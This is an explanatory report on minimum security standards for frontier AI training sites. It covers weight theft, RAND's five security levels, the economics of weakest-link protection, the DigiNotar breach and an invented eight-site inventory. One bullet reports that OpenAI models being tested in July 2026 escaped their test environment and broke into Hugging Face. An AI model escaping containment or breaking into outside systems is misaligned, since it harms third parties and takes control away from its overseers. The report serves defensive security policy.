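# Minimum Security Standards for Frontier AI Training Sites and the Weakest-Link Problem

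## Training sites, model weights and the five security levels

A minimum security standard for frontier AI training sites is a set of requirements that every place holding a copy of an advanced AI model must meet. Frontier models are the most capable models of their time. The company that trains one, called the developer, uses many connected places, which other companies, called operators, often own and run. A site is any place that holds the model or has a network path to it, including offices, storage facilities and data centers. Because a thief needs only one complete copy, the model's security depends mainly on the least secure site. This is called the weakest-link problem, and a security floor, meaning a common minimum for all sites, is a way to reduce it.

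### What a training site contains

AI models are trained on a cluster, a large group of AI chips connected by fast networks so that they can train one model together. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides an AI data center into four zones. The computing zone contains densely packed accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic), which do the training. One kind of link connects the chips inside a rack and another connects the racks, so the whole cluster works as a single supercomputer. The storage zone holds the training data and the models. It often draws data from systems elsewhere and may share models with outside parties. The access zone checks the identity of users and administrators and connects the cluster to outside networks. Administrators use the management zone to configure the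 machines, schedule jobs, grant permissions and monitor the rest of the data center.

The management network, which is easy to overlook, includes the tools that update firmware and assign work, as well as baseboard management controllers, small processors that let administrators control servers remotely. An intruder who takes over this network can spread across an entire cluster, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). Most traffic in a training cluster runs between machines inside the building, in volumes that ordinary inspection tools may be unable to handle. A site can therefore guard its perimeter well and still barely monitor activity inside it.

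Guo and Tomlinson leave fences, buildings, power and cooling systems, suppliers and staff to a companion project. Splitting up the guidelines this way is sensible, but a thief can get in through any of these routes, so a minimum standard for whole sites must cover them all.

### Weights and checkpoints

Training produces the model weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an answer. RAND, a US research organization, estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. A defender could notice a file of that size crossing a network, but it would fit on a few portable drives.

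Long training runs suffer hardware failures, so the cluster regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and resumes from the latest one when something breaks. The Foundation for American Innovation describes a checkpoint as also being a portable copy of the model. One from late in the run is worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished weights. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a cross-industry task force on AI security, observed that researchers at AI companies sometimes still had weights on their own hardware and laptops.

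Someone who steals a model's weights avoids nearly all the cost of producing them. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. To run a stolen model, a thief needs computing power and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. In 2024, RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. At that price, the $78 million reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report on government approval of frontier models, treats access to the weights as functionally equivalent to having trained the model.

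The developer's safeguards do not stop a thief from misusing stolen weights. Filters on requests and answers, account limits and staff who look for misuse are all separate from the weights, so they do not apply to the stolen copy. The developer has also trained the model to refuse certain requests, but Thiergart points out that a thief can remove that training. The developer cannot recall the stolen copy.

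*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's work to the techniques and know-how behind the models, which are also worth stealing. These are much harder to contain because they can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Weights are easier to protect because they are bulky, a developer can keep them in a few places, and most people who use a model never need to read the file.

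### Theft, tampering and disabling a site

Theft can leave a site running normally, and the developer may not find out for years. An intruder can also tamper with a checkpoint or the training data so that the model is weaker or behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Thiergart worries about covert sabotage gradual enough that the developer sees only disappointing results and wasted computing time. She thinks the incentive for it grows as AI systems take over more of AI research, because a rival who sets back the leading project at the right moment might put it out of the race permanently.

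An attacker can also put a site out of action. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, described such attacks in an April 2025 report. TIME, which saw a redacted version, reported that one attack would cost as little as $20,000 and could shut a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. The method is redacted, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The reasoning is that many critical components come mostly or only from China and have multi-year waiting lists, so losing one can idle everything that depends on it.

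These harms differ in how far they spread. A theft at one site exposes the model everywhere, and an altered checkpoint does damage wherever someone loads it. If an electrical transformer is wrecked, the developer loses the output of only one building. RAND's security levels address the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and leave integrity and availability out of scope, so a site can have a high rating and still be easy to shut down.

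### RAND's five levels

Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND began by interviewing 32 experts, including national security staff and security staff at frontier AI companies, and compiling a list of 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. They generally included a method only if there was evidence of its real-world use, or if enough experts considered it likely or could testify to it.

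The 38 attack vectors fall into nine categories. Four are familiar in computer security: running unauthorized code, misusing existing credentials, undermining the access control system and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual routes into data or networks, physical intrusion, supply chain attacks and human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and planting job candidates. One vector, the existence of additional, less secure copies of sensitive data, bears directly on the weakest-link problem. RAND warns that an attacker can take the weights from a neglected copy even if the system is secure in every other respect. Spending more to defend against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

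RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" and asked experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack vector was for each class. If a vector scored above 1 for a class, RAND put the measures against it in the corresponding security level or a lower one. Each level also includes all the measures of the levels below it. The table gives the upper end of each class, using figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint from the 2024 report.

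| Security level | Attackers it should stop | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every target at random | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an employee with inside access | $1 million |
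| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years | $1 billion |

The budget and headcount figures in the last two rows understate what these attackers can do. Attackers at SL4 and SL5 also have legal cover and the power to intercept communications. The 1,000 experts in the SL5 class have skills years ahead of anything public, as well as infrastructure that a state has developed over decades. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each mount more than 100 SL4-class operations a year, while the SL5 class covers only the few operations a state gives top priority. The feasibility scores describe a single operation, so a target that draws many attempts is more likely to be breached than the scores suggest.

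RAND also defines SL5 more cautiously than SL3. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system could "plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attackers. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and expected that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since turned that level into a draft standard, but *No one is safe* (ProtoThema, 2026), citing the Financial Times, put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three.

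The five security levels rest on expert judgment. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. They give developers, operators and governments a shared vocabulary for saying which attacker a site should withstand, but someone still has to turn that into requirements that an outsider can check.

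### The public record of thefts and attacks

The clearest cases are leaks. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cited a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and a leak that the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed in January 2024.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, presumably because they do not count leaks as theft. A more recent Financial Times account of weak defenses at OpenAI and Anthropic also contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news report.

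Other incidents at AI companies involved something short of the weights:

- In early 2023 a hacker reportedly got into an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed their products and technologies. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* relates that the company told its staff and board but not the public, and that the hacker seemed to be an individual without government ties. The intruder is not believed to have reached training data or algorithms.
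- A Google engineer left with more than 500 documents relating to chip design, by Thiergart's account.
- In April 2026 outsiders reportedly gained use of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access, a case that *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts. They could query the model, but they did not take its weights.
- In July 2026 models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*.

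The sample is small and uneven, but in the cases involving OpenAI's forum, Google and Mythos Preview, access came through an employee, a contractor or a side system, and none of the accounts describes an attack on a training cluster. This is consistent with what RAND's experts generally agreed, that insiders are a significant source of risk.

The Gladstone report, by the brothers Edouard and Jeremie Harris, draws on a year of research and a visit to one large data center with former US special forces personnel. TIME reported that national security officials and data center operators told the brothers about an attack on a top US technology company's AI data center in which intellectual property was stolen. They also heard about an attempted attack on a single component of a similar facility, which would have knocked the facility offline for months if it had worked. TIME names neither company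 and doesn't specify what was stolen, so "intellectual property" might mean model weights or chip layouts. Both stories are second-hand and remain allegations, though they come from people in a position to know.

A former OpenAI researcher also described two weaknesses that would let a state steal weights. One had reportedly gone unfixed for months after someone raised it on the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated and did not reflect its current security practices.

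The lack of a confirmed theft is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. AI companies have no general duty to tell the public when a model gets out of its test environment. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, contrasts this with the state's requirement that hacked companies disclose data breaches. More advanced intruders usually go unnoticed for years, and many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If a capable state had already copied a frontier model, the public record might look much as it does now.

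## How one weak site raises the risk for all the others

There is too little public information to show how often thieves succeed at any kind of site. Economists and security researchers have instead built simple models in which several parties share protection. These models help explain how much a badly defended site adds to the total risk and why its owner might not improve its defenses.

### Adding up the risk across sites

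Suppose a developer keeps full copies of a model's weights at n sites, and pᵢ is the chance that someone steals the copy at site i within a year. Site i then gets through the year safely with a chance of 1 − pᵢ. If the risks are independent, meaning that a theft at one site makes a theft at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that every site gets through is the product of those numbers. The chance of at least one theft is the remainder:

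P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

Suppose nine sites each have a 1% chance of theft in a given year and a tenth has a 20% chance. The chance that all nine strong sites avoid theft is 0.99⁹, or 91.4%. Multiplying by the weak site's 80% chance of avoiding theft gives 73.1%, which leaves a 26.9% chance of at least one theft. The percentages are invented, but they show that improving security at the weak site would reduce the overall risk most.

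The middle column of the table applies the formula. The right-hand column is for a thief who makes only one attempt, at the easiest site. For that column, each site's percentage is the chance that an attempt there succeeds.

| Situation | Chance of at least one theft in a year | Chance of success for one attempt at the easiest site |
|---|---|---|
| Nine sites at 1%, one at 20% | 26.9% | 20% |
| Risk halved at the nine strong sites | 23.5% | 20% |
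| No risk at all at the nine strong sites | 20% | 20% |
| Weak site brought down to 2% | 10.5% | 2% |
| Weak site no longer holds or can reach the weights | 8.6% | 1% |

Halving the risk at the nine stronger sites lowers the total risk by 3.4 percentage points, while fixing the weak site lowers it by 16.4. Even perfect security at the nine stronger sites would leave the developer at higher risk than an ordinary fix at the weak one.

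Under the formula, removing one percentage point of risk at a strong site lowers the total risk by 0.74 points, nearly as much as the 0.91 points from doing the same at the weak site. The weak site matters mainly because it has much more risk to remove, and if security spending has diminishing returns, as economists usually assume, the first points removed there cost the least.

The risk also builds up over time. If each site's annual risk stays the same, the original ten sites have a 79% chance of at least one theft in five years. Repairing the weak site lowers that to 42%, which is still high.

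Independence is a strong assumption, since one stolen password might open several sites, or a theft at one might put the others on guard. The assumption makes little difference in this example, because the combined risk can't be lower than the largest single risk (20%) or higher than the sum of all the risks (29%). It matters much more when many sites are equally weak.

### A thief who picks the easiest site

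The formula gives each site a fixed rate of theft, but real thieves choose their targets. A thief who picked one of the ten sites at random would succeed 2.9% of the time, while one who knew which site was weak would succeed 20% of the time. In the right-hand column, extra spending at the strong sites achieves nothing until someone repairs the weak one. In *Weakest Target Security Games with Heterogeneous Agents* (2011), the defining feature of the weakest-link game is that an attacker harms everyone by immediately exploiting one party's lack of effort.

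Once the weak site improves, the thief looks for the next weakest. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) gives an example from payment cards. When UK banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops declined as the banks had expected, but they hadn't foreseen how quickly criminals would adapt. Criminals kept cloning UK cards but used them to withdraw cash from foreign machines that lacked the new protections. Fraud in purchases made without presenting a card also rose much higher than the banks had forecast.

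Cutting the weak site's risk from 20% to 1% helps a great deal, but cutting it further to 0.1% does nothing against a thief who can turn to one of the other nine sites. The gain comes from raising every site below a given level of security to that level, as a floor does.

### Who sets the level of the weakest site

The usual formulation of the problem comes from Hirshleifer (1983), *From weakest-link to best-shot*. Hirshleifer pointed out that for some public goods, which benefit everyone in a group, the amount available is the smallest individual contribution (the weakest-link rule), and for others it is the largest (the best-shot rule). Economists had generally assumed it was the sum of all contributions. The standard illustration is Hirshleifer's low-lying island of Anarchia, which Brooks retells in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. Each inhabitant builds a stretch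 of dyke, and once the sea tops the lowest stretch, it floods the whole island.

Protecting copies of one model is a weakest-link problem, like maintaining the dyke. Searching for flaws in a chip that every site uses is closer to a best-shot problem, because if one team finds a flaw and shares the remedy, the other sites don't have to repeat the work. A common minimum standard is poorly suited to that search, and one very good team would be more useful.

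Hirshleifer's main result weakens the case for a minimum standard. He found that people undersupply weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, and best-shot goods more. Someone who neglects their part of a dyke can't rely on the neighbors to make up the difference, so they gain less by shirking. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this in experiments where players contributed in turn, and the results strongly confirmed it. If site owners were in the same position as those players, they might reach a decent level of security without any rules.

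Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models a group in which each party i chooses an effort xᵢ, which costs cᵢ per unit, and gains vᵢ if the system works. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody benefits from exceeding the lowest effort, so the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost, vᵢ/cᵢ, determines the system's reliability. If the parties are identical, the best level of effort they can settle on by themselves is also the best for the group. If their costs differ, reliability falls as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom security is very expensive.

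Owners of AI sites have different amounts at stake. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of failure is e^(−x), where x is the lowest effort made by any owner. An owner acting alone would add effort until the chance of failure fell to c/v, where c is the cost of a unit of effort and v is the amount the owner has at stake. A developer with $100 at stake for every dollar that a unit of effort costs would stop at 1%, while a hosting company with $5 at stake would stop at 20%. Together, both face a 20% chance of failure, because the hosting company's effort is the lowest. In Varian's model, the developer also reduces its effort to that level, since doing more would not lower the risk. The best chance of failure for the two together is (c₁ + c₂)/(v₁ + v₂), which is 2/105, or 1.9%.

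Varian also finds that strict liability, which makes a party pay for the other's losses whatever precautions it took, doesn't generally get them there in weakest-link systems. A negligence rule does, because a court sets a standard of care and only a party that fell short of it has to pay. If one party meets the standard, the other's best choice is to meet it too. The parties could settle on many effort levels, and with a published standard they know which one to expect. A security floor has the same effect, with the advantage that it applies before the loss.

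### Two owners who wait for each other

Even identical owners can get stuck with weak security. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) analyzes parties that can protect themselves against their own lapses but not against a neighbor's. Its main example is airline baggage. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check, but it has no time to examine those arriving from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 started in Malta and changed planes at Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected it at either airport.

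The model also applies to two companies, A and B, that each own a site. An owner that suffers a theft loses L. Protecting a site costs c and reduces the owner's risk of a theft through its own site from p to zero. If the neighbor has not protected its site, the owner also faces a chance q of a loss through that site. A second theft adds no damage, a reasonable simplification for weights because the first thief already has a complete copy.

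Suppose B has invested. A can then pay c and be safe, or pay nothing and expect to lose pL, so A invests if c < pL.

Now suppose B has not invested. If A invests, it pays c and still expects to lose qL through B's site. If A doesn't invest, it expects to lose pL through its own site, plus qL in the share of cases (1 − p) where its own site hasn't already caused the loss. A therefore invests only if

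c + qL < pL + (1 − p)qL,

which simplifies to c < p(1 − q)L.

This second threshold is lower because A's spending is wasted whenever B's carelessness would cause A a loss anyway. If c is below p(1 − q)L, each owner invests whatever the other does. If c is above pL, neither invests. If c is between the two thresholds, each invests only if the other does.

With p = 0.2, q = 0.3, L = $1 billion and c = $170 million, the thresholds are $140 million and $200 million, so c falls in the middle range. The table shows each owner's security spending plus expected losses, in millions of dollars.

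| | B invests | B does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| A invests | A: 170, B: 170 | A: 470, B: 200 |
| A does not invest | A: 200, B: 470 | A: 440, B: 440 |

The top-left and bottom-right outcomes are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither owner can do better by changing course alone. If both invest, an owner that stops raises its own cost from $170 million to $200 million. If neither invests, an owner that starts raises its own cost from $440 million to $470 million. Both owners can therefore act sensibly and still fail to invest, although each would be $270 million better off if both invested. A minimum standard that binds both owners would get them to invest, and neither has a financial reason to object to it. In this example, a fine of just over $30 million for failing to invest would be enough, because an owner saves at most $30 million by not investing.

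The argument doesn't require q to be larger than p. With the other figures unchanged, both equilibria exist for any q above 0.15. That includes the simplest case, where two equally exposed sites hold the same weights, both owners lose the same amount if either site is robbed, and q equals p. The value of q can exceed p if intruders mostly use a neighbor's site as a way in, but Kunreuther and Heal expect it to be no larger than p on a computer network, since a machine has to catch a virus before it can pass it on.

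A more serious objection is that the owners could solve the problem without compulsion. If A invests first and B can see it, B's best reply is to invest too, which costs it $170 million instead of $200 million. Varian reaches a similar conclusion for weakest-link systems: when the parties move in turn and watch each other, they end up at the best of the available equilibria. But companies have good reasons not to publish details of their defenses, and an outsider can't easily tell a well-run site from one that only looks well run. In the middle range, much of the value of a binding floor lies in assuring each owner that the other has invested, which it can do only if someone checks.

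Whether a larger group makes it harder for one owner to go first depends on how the harm spreads. A bomb can destroy only one plane, so as the number of airlines grows, the risk each one faces from the others falls slightly and its incentive to invest rises slightly. In a network, one compromised machine can endanger all the rest, so the incentive to go first weakens as the group grows. An owner with n − 1 unprotected neighbors invests only if c < p(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹L. That threshold is $140 million with two owners, as before, $48 million with five, and about $8 million with ten.

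By the same arithmetic, one holdout's decision to invest can lead others to invest without being compelled. Suppose there are ten owners and protection costs $130 million each. While three remain unprotected, each of them has a threshold of $98 million and won't invest. If one of the three invests anyway, the threshold for the other two rises to $140 million and both follow. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) works out the conditions for this kind of tipping when the parties differ. A regulator might therefore not need to compel every owner to invest. But if protection costs $170 million, as in the two-owner example, no owner will invest until all nine others have.

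When protection costs more than pL, assurance that a neighbor will invest is not enough to make an owner invest. If protection costs $250 million, an owner whose neighbor has already invested is still better off accepting an expected loss of $200 million. Both would gain by investing together, since each would pay $250 million instead of facing an expected loss of $440 million, but each would gain more if only the other invested, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A minimum standard can still make both owners better off in this range, but it needs credible penalties because each owner would be tempted to cheat.

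### Losses that fall on outsiders

So far the calculation includes only the owners' losses. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argue that private firms are likely to underinvest in security because others bear part of the harm from a breach, including harm to national security and to competitors.

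Even a single owner with no neighbors can spend too little on security. Suppose spending $250 million would remove a 20% chance of losing $1 billion. The owner would save only $200 million in expected losses, so it declines. If a theft would also cost outsiders $1 billion, the combined expected saving is $400 million and the investment is worth making. Better information or more trust between companies won't change the owner's decision, because the owner has judged its own interests correctly. Kunreuther and Heal cite building codes as a familiar response to the same problem, because when a building collapses, neighbors and the local economy suffer losses that the developer had no reason to count.

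The size of the gap for AI companies is unknown. A developer whose whole value rests on one model has a great deal to lose from a theft, so it may come close to protecting the model properly. For a landlord or cloud provider, the model is one customer's property among many, and most of the damage from a theft would fall on others. The case for a minimum security standard is therefore probably strongest at sites the developer doesn't own.

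Böhme and Moore offer another explanation for low spending, which might seem to weaken the case for a minimum standard. Defenders often don't know which weakness an attacker will find easiest, so it can be rational to protect a few things, wait to see what attackers exploit, and fix that. In a simulation with 25 possible threats and moderate uncertainty, a defender who had to buy all its defenses at the outset chose 12, while one who could add more later started with nine. The second defender suffered attacks in 6.1% of rounds, compared with 2.4% for the first, but earned a 52.8% return on its security spending, compared with 31.2%.

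That strategy of waiting to learn from attacks is sound for card fraud but suits model weights badly, because it depends on surviving the early attacks and noticing them. In the simulation, an attack cost $25,000 and the asset was worth $1 million, so the defender could afford to learn from experience. A developer can't undo the theft of its weights and may not find out about it for years. Böhme and Moore add that their model counts only the defender's private costs, and that a low level of spending may suit a company but still call for a public response.

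The most direct test of a compulsory minimum is a simulation of ransomware attacks. In *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025) modeled 5,000 companies and 50 criminal groups, with ransom sizes, recovery costs and security budgets based on published data. In each round, every company invested in security, bought insurance or did nothing, depending on which had the lowest expected cost. With no required minimum, the companies lost everything in all 100 runs. They ended up better off when each had to spend at least 2% of its resources on security every round, even though this rule overrode choices that had been individually optimal.

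With a 1% minimum, the companies still lost everything, but most of the money went to security instead of ransoms. A minimum that is too low can therefore be expensive without reducing total losses.

The comparison with weight theft has limits. The simulated criminals attack only when they expect a profit, which they judge from the average level of defense, so a higher minimum can make attacks unattractive to them. An intelligence agency that wants a particular model doesn't need to profit from stealing it. Hastings and Sethumadhavan don't treat their figures as realistic forecasts, and the 2% is not a target for AI companies. Two lessons still apply to weight theft. Decisions that are good individually can produce a bad result overall, and a minimum has to pass some threshold before it helps.

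### DigiNotar, 2011

Website security is a real example of this. When a browser connects to a secure site, it checks the site's identity using a digital certificate issued by a company called a certificate authority. In 2011 browsers trusted about 600 of these authorities, and any one of them could issue a certificate for any website. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, concluded that the whole system was only as secure as the weakest authority.

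The weak link turned out to be DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued security certificates for websites. The security firm Fox-IT investigated, and its report, *Black Tulip* (2012), gives the sequence of events. An intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers on June 17, 2011, reached the protected part of the network on July 1, and issued the first false certificate on July 10. DigiNotar noticed on July 19, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the intrusion. But it had missed a false certificate for Google's domains, which someone used for weeks in August to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all in Iran, who thought they had a secure connection to Google.

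Google could not have prevented this by protecting its own servers better. The investigators identified 531 false certificates and found that the intruder had compromised all eight servers that managed DigiNotar's certificate authorities. Because the intruder had also tampered with the logs on those servers, nobody could establish what other false certificates existed. Browser makers had to stop trusting DigiNotar altogether, and the company went bankrupt.

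The incentives resembled those in the models. Users couldn't choose a more secure authority, because their browsers accepted all of them. ENISA observed that websites therefore had little reason to pick a more secure one. An authority that spent heavily on security would have borne the full cost, while its customers remained exposed to breaches at the other 599.

DigiNotar also shows that a minimum standard can exist on paper yet do little to strengthen the weakest member. An independent auditor checked the company every year against a European standard for certificate authorities, but investigators still found weak administrator passwords, no antivirus protection and too little logging.

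Browser makers could expel DigiNotar because it was small. An intruder had also attacked Comodo, a certificate authority with about a quarter of the world market, in March 2011. ENISA said that authorities of that size were arguably too large to fail. A developer that gets most of its computing power from one operator would also struggle to carry out a threat to leave.

The parallel with AI sites is imperfect. A weak AI site endangers only the models it holds or can reach, whereas a weak certificate authority endangered every website. But nobody can cancel stolen weights the way browser makers could cancel DigiNotar's certificates within weeks.

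### When a common floor helps little

A security floor reduces the risk from sites that are weaker than the rest, but if all the sites are equally inadequate, there is no outlier to fix. Suppose a strong attacker has a 30% chance of stealing the weights from each of ten sites. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Halving the risk at every site would be a major achievement, but the overall chance would still be 80%. Getting it below 10% would require cutting the risk at each site to about 1%. Keeping the weights at only two of the sites, without improving security at either, would lower the overall chance to 51%, so against this attacker, keeping fewer copies helps more than a modest floor.

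RAND's levels suggest that a floor at SL2 could greatly reduce opportunistic thefts while barely slowing a leading intelligence agency. Varian's analysis of attackers supports this. If security takes little effort relative to the value of what it protects, and attacking takes a lot of effort relative to the prize, the attacker gives up and the defender needs to do only enough to deter new attempts. If the attacker has the better ratio of effort to reward, the defender has to make the maximum effort and the attacks continue. A state that wants a frontier model badly enough is likely to have the better ratio. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich point out that foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems.

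Identical defenses create a different problem because they can share a flaw. If an attacker has a chance s of finding a flaw common to all sites, the total risk becomes 1 − (1 − s)∏(1 − pᵢ). With ten sites at 1% each and s at 5%, the total is 14.1%, compared with 9.6% without a common flaw. Even if every owner improves its own site, the total can't fall below 5%.

Using different products at each site can increase the risk of theft, because a thief needs only one copy of the model and each additional product is another possible way in. Suppose any given product has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw that an attacker discovers. If ten sites use ten different products, the chance that at least one site is open to the attacker is about 40%. If all ten use the same product, it is 5%. The chance may be higher for a product that every site uses, because a flaw that opens ten sites is worth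 more effort to find, but it would have to exceed 40% to reverse the comparison.

Varied equipment is much more useful within a site and against sabotage. Two barriers that each fail 10% of the time will both fail 1% of the time if their weaknesses are unrelated, but up to 10% of the time if they share a weakness. An attacker who wants to shut down all ten sites at once has a 5% chance of success if the sites share a product and almost none if they don't. So a minimum standard that puts the same equipment at every site need not make theft easier, as long as the successive barriers within each site don't depend on the same component.

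DigiNotar had that dependence. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, Fox-IT's interim report (Prins, 2011), describes eight certificate servers kept in a physically very secure room but reachable over the management network. All eight belonged to one Windows domain, a group of machines administered together, so a single username and password gave access to every server. The password was weak enough to guess by brute force.

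Isolation can make a minimum standard less necessary. Brooks objects to the story of Anarchia on the grounds that an islander with a careless neighbor can build a dyke around their own plot, including the side facing the neighbor, so that the neighbor's low dyke no longer matters. On a square island divided in half, this dyke would be 50% longer than the owner's share of a shared outer dyke, and so would cost 50% more. The shared dyke is cheaper if everyone can agree on its height, and Brooks concludes that collective protection is sometimes better and sometimes worse than letting people protect themselves.

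For AI sites, the extra wall means cutting or tightly restricting the connections between a weak site and the places that hold the weights. An office that holds no weights and can't reach any doesn't expose the model to theft, however poor its security. In the example of ten sites, isolating the weak one this way lowers the total risk to 8.6%, which is lower than it would be if the site were repaired. But the wall has to work. DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 segments, but its firewall had many exceptions, and the intruder moved from the web servers to the office network and then to the certificate servers.

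Sites that train one model together can't isolate themselves completely because they have to keep exchanging updates, and tampering at one site can spread through the shared run. Even when isolation keeps an intruder from reaching the other sites, it doesn't protect the model if the weak site has a complete copy, because the intruder can steal the weights there.

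## Listing the sites, suppliers and copies to be covered

A developer can't repair or isolate a weak site it has forgotten about, so the first practical step is to list every place that holds the weights or can reach them. The payment card industry has had the same problem. Its standards body said in a press release, published by Dark Reading as *Guidance Clarifies Scoping Principles Outlined in the PCI Data Security Standard* (2016), that breached companies often hadn't known the affected systems held card data.

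### What belongs on the list

The PCI Security Standards Council sets a strict test for leaving a system out of scope. The company has to assume that an intruder already controls the system. If the intruder could then affect the security of the systems that hold payment card data, the system stays in scope. usd's *PCI DSS New Guidance on Scoping and Network Segmentation* describes the three resulting groups: systems that hold the data, systems that connect to them or can affect their security, and everything else.

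For an AI developer, the places that hold the data are those with a copy of the weights. RAND's 2024 study considered five settings, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list as training, research, internal use, service to the public and on-premises deployment. In on-premises deployment, the model runs on a customer's own machines, so each such customer adds a site.

Connected systems are easier to miss. They include offices whose staff log in to the training cluster, the networks that administrators use to manage servers, and the firms that repair the hardware. The PCI Security Standards Council says attackers commonly start with a system the company had ruled out of scope and use it to get into others.

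Contracts and network diagrams show only where the copies ought to be, so a developer also has to search its storage for files of the right size and check its transfer records to find where they are. Guo and Tomlinson describe data transfer nodes, machines that move data between a data center's internal storage and outside systems. These nodes are an obvious place to log every copy that leaves.

### An invented developer with eight sites

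Suppose a developer called Larkfield trains one frontier model and serves it to users in two countries. Its inventory might look like this.

| Site | What it holds | Who runs it | What it connects to | Would a breach expose the full weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training cluster | Current weights and recent checkpoints | Cloud company | Sites 2, 3, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| 2. Checkpoint storage | Checkpoints from every training run | Storage company | Site 1 | Yes |
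| 3. Main serving site | Finished weights | Cloud company | Sites 1, 4 and 6; the internet | Yes |
| 4. Serving site abroad | Finished weights | A landlord runs the building, Larkfield the servers | Site 3; the internet | Yes |
| 5. Research office | Officially no weights, but an old checkpoint is still on a test server | Larkfield | Site 1, through staff logins | Yes |
| 6. Remote management center | No weights, but control over servers | Cloud company | Every server at sites 1 and 3 | Yes, through those servers |
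| 7. Repair depot | Failed drives | Maintenance contractor | No network link, but its technicians enter sites 1 and 3 | Possibly, if the drives aren't encrypted |
| 8. Training data supplier | Training data and an ordinary user account | Supplier | The public interface at site 3 | No |

The first four entries on Larkfield's list are the places where it means to keep weights. A list of only those would have missed the forgotten checkpoint at the office, which is the kind of stray copy Thiergart had in mind when she mentioned weights on researchers' laptops. RAND's SL2 benchmark rules out laptops because it allows weights only on servers, but a test server in an office would meet that requirement and still be a poor place to keep them.

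Staff at the management center can reach the cluster's baseboard management controllers, even though the center holds no weights and may be in a different city. These small processors are used to control servers remotely. They work independently of a server's operating system and can change its firmware and how it starts up. An intruder on a network that reaches such a controller or a similar chip may be able to alter a running model if certain protections are off, according to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*.

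Larkfield can use the connections column to trace how an intruder might move from one site to the next. If the servers abroad can fetch new models from site 3 at any time, an intruder on those servers may get the next model as well as the current one. If only site 3 can start a transfer, a breach abroad exposes only what Larkfield has already sent.

### Suppliers that hold no weights

Larkfield's data supplier gets a "no" in the last column, but a breach in spring 2026 showed why such suppliers still need watching. Mercor, a startup that recruits experts to produce training data, counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mercor confirmed a breach that came through one of its own suppliers. Hackers had planted code that steals login credentials in LiteLLM, a free tool for connecting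 applications to AI services. The code was removed within hours of its discovery, but Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

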